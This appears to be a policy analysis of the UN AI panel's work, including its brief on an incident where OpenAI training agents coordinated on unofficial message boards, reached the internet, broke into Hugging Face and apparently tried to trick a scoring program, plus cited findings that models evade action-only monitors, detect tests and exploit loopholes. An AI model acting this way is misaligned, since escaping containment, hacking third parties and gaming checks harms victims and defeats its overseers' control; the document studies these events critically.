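In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent. Secret military or corporate clusters would not appear in these figures. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable AI models. Some stages of the supply chain are even more concentrated. ASML in Europe, TSMC in East Asia and Nvidia in the United States each have at least 80 per cent of the world market for an essential step in making advanced AI chips.

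The panel fears that such concentration could let a few firms charge high prices, escape accountability and influence the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Concentration also affects who can assess the risks. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, so they depend on systems they cannot inspect.

The companies have kept growing. The panel's chart showed five AI developers with combined revenue of $73 billion a year, including $47 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

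### The evidence dilemma

The panel uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face between making major decisions about AI before they have good evidence and waiting for the evidence, by which time it may be too late to act. For example, a government that requires expensive safety tests now may be guarding against a danger that never appears, but if it waits for a disaster to prove that the danger is real, the tests will come too late to help the victims.

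Secrecy makes the dilemma worse, because it can keep evidence from the people who need it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach happened before the panel published its report, but the panel could not have taken it into account.

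The panel points out that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and mostly choose which results to share with governments. Tucker and colleagues object that the report relies on the same kind of evidence without explaining how it corrects for the companies' control over it. The report's account of AI hacking, for example, draws on material from Anthropic. The objection is sound, but the panel had few alternatives because it may only review existing research. It could at least have marked which findings came from companies describing their own products.

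The report calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes several responses. Researchers could build harder tests that require a model to carry out real tasks, and examine its internal workings for signs of dishonesty. Companies could keep monitoring models after release and report incidents. Better tests would need more money, and outsiders could examine the internal workings of a private model only if its owner gave them deeper access.

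Bengio said at the launch that recommending policies would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. The report does not always avoid recommendations. It says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and it describes a UN-based forum for governments, scientists and developers as a promising option, both of which are closer to advice than to evidence.

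### What the military exclusion leaves out

According to Section 4.2 of the report, the panel did not examine military AI or lethal autonomous weapons because, under the resolution, "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue are limited to the non-military domain". Malicious uses of chemistry and biology also fall outside the mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain", according to the same section.

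Negotiators widened this restriction. A United Nations draft from late June 2025 excluded military AI only from the scope of the resolution itself, but the July draft excluded it from all of the panel's work. The exclusion probably made agreement easier, because governments with advanced military programmes had less reason to object. The resolution does not mention chemical or biological weapons, but the panel interpreted the restriction as covering them. That interpretation is reasonable, since an army that used AI to design a weapon would be using it for a military purpose.

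The panel can still study terrorists and other non-state actors, but it could conclude little about them in section 4.1. Studies suggest that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents. Yet the panel says the actual extent of the risk, and the conditions in which someone could deliberately cause a pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

Suppose a cult with two biology graduates asks a commercial AI model to help it grow and release a dangerous virus. The panel may assess this case. It could start with Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the models dated from mid-2025, and graduates might benefit more than novices. The panel could also examine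 how easily users can remove safeguards from downloaded models. It could then describe which steps AI makes easier and which still need practical skill, even if it could not give a reliable probability of an attack.

Suppose a defence ministry gives the same model to a secret laboratory, where 50 trained scientists use it to make the same virus spread more easily. The panel is not allowed to assess this case, although the laboratory would have far more skill and money than the cult. The virus would be just as dangerous if it escaped by accident. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids such work, but it has no inspectors or scientific body to assess the risk.

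The panel's civilian findings would still be somewhat useful here. If it found that AI could help redesign viruses, anyone could infer that a military laboratory might do the same. But nobody at the UN would be responsible for estimating how much more a well-funded state could achieve, and a reader might mistake the panel's estimate for the whole risk from AI and biology. The panel should state with any such estimate that state weapons programmes are not included.

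Section 4.2 does not explain how to treat borderline cases, such as a civilian university working under a defence contract or a terrorist group with secret help from a government. A government could try to keep the panel away from a risky project by calling the project military.

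## Can the AI panel assess a dangerous incident quickly and well?

The AI panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. That is fast for a UN body, and the brief's main facts are correct. But the panel had to rely on what the companies and one outside investigator had released, and it drew a conclusion about safeguards in its press release that this evidence can't support.

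### What the agents did

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI trained and tested AI agents on hacking exercises. By July it was running tens of thousands of them in sandboxes, computer environments meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. On 12 May, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Agents later used an internal software tool as a message board. After OpenAI rebuilt the tool, they made a new board, according to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), and by 9 July they had found a way onto the internet.

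Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data, with no human directing the individual steps. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board that week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

The known damage was small. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face had found no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models, but was still checking whether customer data was safe. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. The agents never copied themselves elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the company could presumably still switch them off.

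Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that a model had attacked it, but did not know whose model it was. OpenAI identified the model four days later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation in August. The brief came 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and 62 days after OpenAI's.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach began |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Agents begin to break into Hugging Face | 0 |
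| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 6 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible | 11 |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | 47 |
| 21 September | The AI panel publishes its brief | 73 |

### Evidence by permission

The panel's web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists the evidence as the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel had no power to demand more evidence.

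Some of this evidence is quite good. Hugging Face, the victim, described the attack before anyone had identified the attacker, so its account is a check on OpenAI's. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports that METR read the agents' messages and transcripts, which is far more than outsiders normally see.

But METR got that access because OpenAI engaged it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explains that METR's review was meant to be brief and limited to specific questions, and that METR said it was not a comprehensive search for root causes. The panel could not make OpenAI's engineers answer questions, rerun the tests on the company's systems or check whether OpenAI had held back relevant records. This case fits well with the general complaint in Csernatoni's *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (2026) that AI companies retain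 considerable power over the terms of their own scrutiny.

The missing evidence matters most for judging the agents' motives. The companies and METR agree about whose agents did it, but not about why. Hugging Face's analysts thought that the agents had inferred that the answers to the exercises were stored there, and had tried to cheat. METR found that agents mostly joined out of curiosity about the program that scored their work, hoping to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the right answer, but wrote in their reasoning that the scoring program also required a particular method, which it did not. The panel had to judge the agents' goals from material that these three well-informed organisations had interpreted differently.

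### Three conditions for losing control

The panel's argument rests on three conditions that researchers have long thought could lead to loss of control: an AI system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people want), it can pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. In the press release, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said all three occurred together this summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

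The evidence for a permissive environment is very strong. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards it uses for its public products, and it noticed nothing suspicious until six days after the attack had ended. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes a later experiment that recreated only the first step of the incident, in which agents that could not finish a task asked for help on a message board nobody had assigned to them. Changing one line of the environment's setup was enough to prevent that step. None of 70 agents posted a message after the change, although the board was still running.

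The agents were capable of breaking into a real company, but nothing in the incident shows that they could have evaded a determined effort to shut them down.

Whether the agents had a misaligned goal depends on the definition. On all three accounts of their motives, they were pursuing something OpenAI did not want, which meets a weak definition. But none of the accounts shows a lasting goal that they would carry from one task to another. Some agents declined to join the attack, and *Deviant Machines* quotes a message calling it "clearly unethical". The 700 that took part were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, though many of the others may never have found the message board.

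The incident shows that agents can coordinate without permission, break into another company and go unnoticed by their developer for days. The panel infers that more capable agents could do worse, but it makes no prediction and writes in its brief that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood. It also reports that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible, while others dismiss them as highly unlikely.

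The panel is also right not to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. A company that has stopped one group of agents has shown only that it could stop that group. But uncertainty isn't evidence of danger either, and the press release goes too far. The panel calls overlooked cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident, then concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". If OpenAI neglected basic precautions, the incident cannot show that those precautions fail when a company takes them. The panel itself, in the sentence before that conclusion, leaves open whether they would work against agents able to plan around them.

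Outside experts disagreed about the same point. The security specialist Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup. He still expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety. A week before the brief came out, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offered what they called a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

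### Was this a machine failure or a company failure?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published the most detailed criticism two weeks later, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object to the panel's choice of case, its description of AI models in human terms, its treatment of corporate liability and its opaque procedure.

They think that choosing an incident with AI agents, and reading it as a potential loss of control, makes an ordinary failure of security and oversight look like a new kind of danger. They are half right, because the panel names the security failure first but then describes the agents' goals as the "more insidious and grave concern". Choosing this incident also made practical sense, since both companies and an independent investigator had reported on it.

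The alternative incidents were harder to study. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public heard of it in September. In the other, agents created fake human identities during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. A panel that cannot demand evidence will tend to pick incidents that are already well documented, and these may not be the most dangerous.

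The panel anticipated the complaint about its language. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and "do not imply humanlike minds or subjective experience". It adds that the behaviour follows from companies' choices about training, testing and access, which partly answers Salvaggio's similar criticism of the July report. But the panel doesn't keep to its own rule. Tucker and colleagues quote a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group, and "willingly" describes a state of mind. The panel could have written that the agents carried on even though their messages mentioned the risk.

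Tucker and colleagues overstate their own case, though. Messages that plan an attack are useful evidence when an attack follows, even if, as they argue, what agents write reflects only which words are plausible given their training and the text in front of them. They also argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because harmful shortcuts are the logical route for agents with a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it. Their explanation has some support from the replication experiment, but it doesn't account for the agents that declined to take part. And a system whose training leads it to break into another company is close to what the panel means by misaligned.

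The panel's brief gives liability less attention than Tucker and colleagues would like, but it does describe civil liability as an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of the costs. It also notes the difficulty of proving causation, defining reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm to pay. Causation is a problem even in this case. According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face's security system recognised the attack but failed to alert the team on call, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that some of the harm was avoidable.

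Tucker and colleagues reply that corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without appealing to disputed catastrophes. That is a sensible way to win over governments that doubt the catastrophes, but it does not show that existing law is adequate. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, shares their confidence in liability but calls for three legal changes to make it work. The panel could not have recommended such changes, because under its mandate it may not prescribe policy.

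The complaint about procedure is the hardest to answer. The panel named its main sources and promised to keep earlier versions of the brief available, but the press release doesn't say which members wrote the brief, who checked it or whether anyone stood aside. One member works for Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and readers should be able to find out whether she took part. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days later, at the Security Council, Bengio called for advanced AI to be licensed. He was free to do so, but it made the panel's position more awkward because people may easily mistake a co-chair's opinion for the panel's.

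### Publishing before the editing was finished

The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders could read it during the General Assembly's High-Level Week, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). This left the panel 26 days to absorb METR's findings. A brief written that quickly probably gets less scrutiny than an annual report, although the panel wrote its first annual report in only about six weeks.

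The press release shows signs of haste, such as a quotation that repeats a sentence. A more serious risk is that others will repeat mistakes before the panel can correct them. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), dated the same month as the brief, already cites it. The UN's own news service, in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), wrote that the hack of Hugging Face took place between May and July. But those dates cover all the agents' misconduct, and the hack itself took only a few days in July. The headline also presented the brief as a call for action, though the brief made no recommendations.

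The panel could have published even faster, but the result would not have been very useful. The OECD's incident monitor had an entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its AI-written summary classifies the event but does not examine competing explanations. If the panel had waited until November, it could have used the replication experiment, but leaders would have met in September without any independent assessment.

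On balance, the panel was right to publish the brief early, provided that it revises it as evidence arrives. At the end of September, the panel's web page still listed only the first version, and by early December the panel seems not to have published a revised version or a second brief.

### How air accident investigators get their evidence

The panel suggests aviation as one source of ideas for managing AI. Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation sets international rules for investigating air accidents, and these rules solve several of the panel's problems. The state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Its investigators are entitled to the wreckage, the flight recorders and the air traffic control records, and the states that built, registered or operated the aircraft may send representatives. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent another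 accident, not to assign blame or liability.

Air accident investigators also have a standard way to balance speed with care. For a large aircraft, they should send a preliminary report to the other states involved within 30 days and aim to finish the final report within a year. When a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Indonesian investigators took 30 days to release preliminary findings based on the flight recorder and almost a year to publish their conclusions. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia between the two reports, which shows that waiting for certainty can be dangerous and that an early report may not be enough to prevent the next accident.

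In the Hugging Face case, the agents' messages and transcripts were the closest equivalent to a flight recorder. A crash investigator would have had the right to take them, but METR needed OpenAI's cooperation, and the panel worked from what METR and the companies published. AI investigators have one advantage over crash investigators because they can run the same software again under slightly different conditions. This works best if the developer has to preserve the exact model and test environment.

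Investigators must also find out that an accident has happened. Days after the brief came out, the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, revealed that OpenAI had told it about an AI model that targeted the agency's statistics website more than 16,000 times between April and June. UNCTAD said it had lost no confidential information and called for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N.* (2026). Publicity can prompt some disclosures without a legal duty. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts disclosures by two other AI labs among the responses to the Hugging Face breach. But a company has little reason to disclose an embarrassing accident that nobody else has noticed.

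The UN could copy the aviation model without seizing anyone's records. Its civil aviation agency sets the international rules and usually leaves investigations to states, whose national laws give investigators their powers. The AI panel could work similarly if governments required companies to report serious incidents, gave national investigators access to the logs, and agreed to share the findings with the panel.

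## How do governments assess these risks, and how could their work be joined to the UN's?

Governments assess destructive technologies in different ways. The US government commissioned a review of published research on global catastrophes, the UK government ranks national emergencies in a secret assessment and publishes a version of it, and several countries have institutes that test AI models. Governments already do some of this work together, mostly on AI, but their results are hard to combine because they choose different scenarios, periods and thresholds of harm. A UN body could help most by first persuading them to report their findings in a common form.

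### A US law that asked for a 30-year estimate

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment of events that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, they must work with senior officials across the government, including the armed forces, the FBI and the Energy Department's nuclear security staff. The first report was due within a year, and another every ten years after that.

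Each report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years, describe the assessment's limits, and explain the risks to lay readers. A UN assessor would do similar work.

The department gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the assessment was published around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline.

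The RAND team searched research databases for unclassified studies, so the assessment that the public can read uses none of the country's nuclear secrets, even though the Act involves officials who hold them. The team asked how each hazard could lead to a catastrophe, how many people might die, and what would happen to ecosystems, governments and people's ability to live decent lives. It also asked how good the evidence was for each hazard and whether the risk would change in the next decade.

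Congress had asked for a combined 30-year estimate, but the report's summary does not contain one. Willis and colleagues explain that the evidence is too thin for many of the hazards, and that the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability would mislead more than it informed. They instead describe chains of events, which can help a government see where it might intervene. This is a sensible way to handle AI, where the evidence was especially weak. But a committee dividing money between vaccines and asteroid telescopes has to make some judgement about likelihood, and it will have to rely on less informed people if the experts don't provide one.

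They concluded that AI is dangerous mainly because it makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". It might, for example, help someone design a pathogen or give military commanders a false warning of a nuclear attack. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, and found too little evidence to conclude that AI would cause one in the period they considered.

Parts of that chapter are already out of date. The report's evidence on AI and biological weapons includes a 2023 study in which a language model misunderstood which pathogen an attacker should choose. Less than two years after the report came out, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Yet the next report is not due until December 2033, and a ten-year cycle, though fine for supervolcanoes, is much too slow for AI.

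Willis and colleagues found that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that the risk is growing. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80 per cent. Willis and colleagues contradict themselves about extinction. They warn in a summary table that severe ecological damage could cause human extinction, but find in the chapter on nuclear war that no plausible use of past or present arsenals would cause it.

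The chapter makes a better case than the summary. In its scenario, 50 bombs of roughly Hiroshima size hit every city with at least ten million inhabitants. Even on the worst assumptions, the fires would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, compared with 750 to 2,500 million tonnes from the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs. An official who read only the summary would get the wrong answer, which is a danger for any long report with a short summary.

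On pandemics, they found strong evidence that natural outbreaks will become more frequent, but little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. They expect natural pandemics to remain the biggest biological threat over the next decade. To attack with a biological weapon, someone has to acquire a pathogen, process it, turn it into a weapon, and plan and carry out the attack. Failure at any step would probably ruin the attempt, but some of the steps are getting easier. Whether states and some skilled individuals make such an attempt now depends mainly on whether they want to, and published research can reveal very little about that.

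The Act also requires officials to write a strategy for looking after the population in a catastrophe and attach it to federal emergency plans. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise within a year, and Congress must get a report within a year of the exercise. But these deadlines don't start until the strategy exists, and the U.S. Code sets no deadline for writing it. There seems to be no public record of either the strategy or the exercise.

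The federal government also has no formal way to track the lessons from national exercises, such as the one that began in April 2026, according to a congressional analysis reported by Legis1. FEMA's future is uncertain too. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have been reviewing its role, as the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* notes.

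### The UK's secret assessment and its public version

The UK government ranks the dangers facing the country in its secret National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a public version, the National Risk Register. The 2023 edition was the first based directly on the secret assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It covers 95 risks, from heavy snow to attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

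For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate how likely that scenario is within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks, because malicious threats can change much faster. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2 per cent, and a score of 5 means a chance above 25 per cent.

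The impact score also runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, and base the score on the most severe consequences. Experts from industry, charities and universities review the results.

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The likelihood score applies only to a pandemic about this severe, so the chance of any new pandemic, including a mild one, would be higher.

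The method suits its main purpose of helping emergency planners and businesses prepare. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the secret assessment aims to cover a representative range of risks, not every risk, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.

Using a single worst-case scenario to assess risk is less suitable for destructive technologies. Officials rule out the extremes that a UN assessor would care about most, and one scenario shows little about the range of possible outcomes. The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended in 2024 that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios. The government replied in June 2025 that it had reformed its risk assessment extensively but had to go further.

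According to the 2026 guide, the public register leaves out "some highly sensitive areas". The register includes a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies, but readers cannot tell what the secret version contains about a nuclear attack on Britain. They also don't know how many risks are missing, so a danger's absence from the register does not show that the government considers it small.

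The UK government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, one that gradually weakens a country over many years. It covers AI in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which is separate from the register and describes 26 medium- and long-term risks. Officials assess these risks by a different method, so nobody can use the register's scores to compare AI with a pandemic.

In February 2026 a minister was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. The reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), promised only to keep all the risks under review and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science department. When the new edition came out in July, its guide listed several additions, such as disruption to data infrastructure, but not loss of control.

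OpenAI's agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face the day before. The attack took four days, so it was not a gradual decline. A serious loss of control would be an emergency in its own right and deserves its own scenario, although the guide does require officials to show how chronic risks can worsen sudden emergencies, and gives AI-assisted hacking as an example.

### What AI institutes add

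AI security institutes produce new evidence by testing models, whereas the US and UK assessments mostly weigh existing evidence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning that people had relied on to check what they were doing. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions.

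This is direct evidence about loss of control, and it would not exist if governments had only reviewed other people's research. But it measures only what a model can do in a particular test. A risk assessment would also require knowing how well companies guard their real systems and how often agents try to escape.

A reassuring test result may also be misleading, because some models can detect that they are being tested, as the UN's AI panel warned in July. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in the tests.

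Another problem is that governments may use their institutes to support their own industries. In September 2025 the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well be right, but a Chinese official would want someone else to repeat the tests.

China also has its own evaluators. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a safety benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. If the American and Chinese institutes ran each other's tests on the same models, they could learn how much of any disagreement in their results came from the testers rather than the models.

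### How governments already cooperate on AI

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest shared assessment of AI outside the UN. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for it, and the second edition came out in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote it with advice from an expert panel nominated by 29 countries, including China and India, and by the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not among the countries listed, although OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies were among the reviewers.

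The governments' nominees gave technical feedback, but Bengio, as chair, and a writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the text. Because no government had to endorse the findings, none could block them. The drawback is that none has committed itself to them either, and a disclaimer states that they do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported the work.

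Bengio and colleagues dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright from the second edition of their report and concentrated on risks from the most advanced AI, partly to complement the UN's AI panel. The Carnegie paper proposed a similar division of labour in 2024. But the two assessments are not fully independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", so governments should not treat agreement between them as two separate confirmations.

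The institutes also work on tests together through a network. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

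By the time of the new name, the members had run three joint tests:

- In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models on academic knowledge, made-up answers and the use of several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
- In 2025 a larger group led by Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards varied between languages, and so did the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers.
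- Later that year the network tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. The main aim was to find problems with the tests themselves, so the exercise was not a ranking of the models.

These exercises are more informative about measurement than about danger, but that is still useful. If three friendly governments can get different results from the same model, a UN panel should be very cautious about comparing results from governments that used different models and tests.

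### Why national results do not add up

To compare two governments' risk estimates fairly, an assessor has to convert them to the same period. Suppose one government gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance in the next five years, and another gives a different disaster a 30 per cent chance in the next thirty. The second figure is three times as high, but it covers a period six times as long.

Let *p* be the chance of the first disaster in any one year, and suppose that it stays constant. The chance of getting through five years without the disaster is then (1 − *p*)⁵, which must equal 90 per cent:

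(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.90, so *p* ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 per cent a year

Thirty years is six periods of five years, so the chance of at least one disaster in that time is:

1 − 0.90⁶ ≈ 0.47, or about 47 per cent

The first disaster is therefore more likely than the second, which has a chance of only about 1.2 per cent a year. Multiplying 10 per cent by six would give 60 per cent, which is too high because it counts a future with two disasters twice.

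The same problem exists within the UK register, because it uses two different periods. The table shows what each likelihood score would mean over thirty years if the yearly chance stayed constant.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the stated period | Over 30 years, for accidents and natural hazards (five-year period) | Over 30 years, for deliberate attacks (two-year period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 1.2% | Under 3% |
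| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1.2–6% | 3–14% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 6–26% | 14–54% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 26–82% | 54–99% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 82% | Over 99% |

A pandemic and a cyber attack could both score 4 even if the attack were more than twice as likely in any given year. Each score also covers a wide range of probabilities, so a pandemic that scores 4 might have anywhere from about a one in four to a four in five chance of happening over thirty years.

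Estimates of the risk of nuclear war can mislead when they cover different periods. Willis and colleagues list a figure of about 1 per cent from the mathematician Martin Hellman for a large-scale nuclear war, and 1 per cent from a group of experts for a nuclear catastrophe. Hellman's figure is for a single year, while the experts' figure is for the whole period to 2030. The experts made their forecasts in 2022, so their figure works out at about 0.13 per cent a year, roughly an eighth of Hellman's.

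The experts also gave a 3.4 per cent chance by 2050 and 8 per cent by 2100. All three forecasts imply nearly the same yearly chance, between 0.11 and 0.13 per cent, so the higher figures for later dates don't mean that the experts expect the danger to grow.

Converting the figures works only if the yearly chance stays roughly constant, which is doubtful for destructive technologies. An AI system that cannot help an attacker this year may be able to in two years. Extending a two-year estimate for AI to thirty years would produce a precise-looking number with almost no evidence to support it. Governments should estimate the longer period separately, or say that they can't.

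An assessor also can't combine figures from different countries without knowing which ones refer to the same event. Suppose 20 governments each report a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in the next five years. If they all mean the same global pandemic, the chance is still 10 per cent. If they each mean a separate accident at one of their own laboratories, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

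### What a shared template would need

A template for national reports would need to include at least the scenario, the time period, the threshold of harm and the assessors' confidence. The table compares the UK and US assessments on each.

| Entry | UK register | Willis and colleagues | Shared template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The worst plausible version, without extremes | Several paths to a catastrophe | The same scenarios for everyone, including an extreme one |
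| Period | Five years, or two for deliberate attacks | Mostly the next decade | The same short and long periods for every risk |
| Threshold of harm | Harm to the UK | Harm to civilisation worldwide | Deaths and other damage, at home and worldwide |
| Confidence | Not shown on the risk matrix | The quality of the evidence, in words | A separate rating, with reasons |

The threshold matters because the scales barely overlap. An epidemic that killed a million people in Britain would be a catastrophe on the UK's scale but would fall into the lowest of Willis and colleagues' four bands for deaths, "millions or fewer". Unless the threshold is stated, a reader could mistake a national emergency for a threat to civilisation, or the reverse.

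Confidence needs its own entry in the template because it is different from likelihood. Willis and colleagues warn readers not to treat low confidence as low probability. If assessors have low confidence in an estimate of 1 per cent, new evidence could easily change it, and the true figure might be much higher. Governments also use words such as "likely" to mean different things, so the template would have to define them.

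A good entry might read: "A group without state support releases an engineered virus that kills at least a million people worldwide within ten years." Each government would give a range for the likelihood, or leave it blank and explain why. A blank with an explanation is more useful than a made-up number. Allowing blanks would also let governments that share RAND's doubts about probabilities take part.

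### Three ways to coordinate

The simplest approach would be for the UN to collect national reports and publish them together. This would need little money and would not require governments to change their methods. It would also show which governments have not assessed a particular danger. But many governments would probably not take part. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange information every year about matters such as their high-security laboratories, but only a little over half have done so in recent years. Readers would also have to compare the reports themselves and would face all the problems described above.

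In a second approach, governments would agree on common methods. They would keep their own experts and secret evidence but answer the same questions in the same form. This already works within the UK government, whose *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses worst-case scenarios and a five-year period, like most of the national register, so officials can compare the two more easily.

Common methods would make a suspicious estimate easier to spot, though a government could still enter a deliberately low figure for its own laboratories. If nine governments put the chance of a disaster at 5 to 10 per cent and one put it at 0.1 per cent, the others could ask that one for its reasons, since it might have information they lack or be hiding something.

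The main drawback is extra work. National registers are meant for hospitals and local emergency planners, who do not need an estimate of the risk of human extinction over thirty years, so officials would have to produce a second set of answers for the UN. This would be manageable if the UN asked about only five or ten scenarios and left the rest of each register unchanged.

The most ambitious approach is joint assessment, in which experts from several countries examine the same evidence and write one report. The UN's 1988 study of nuclear war worked this way, and so do the AI institutes' joint tests. The great advantage of joint assessment is that experts can find out why they disagree. If two teams get different results from the same AI model, they can compare their instructions, tools and grading to find the cause, which they couldn't do from published scores alone.

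But joint work is slow, and it is hardest where the evidence is most secret. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let a foreign scientist examine its war plans. A joint team could work much more freely on a downloadable AI model or on published research about pandemics.

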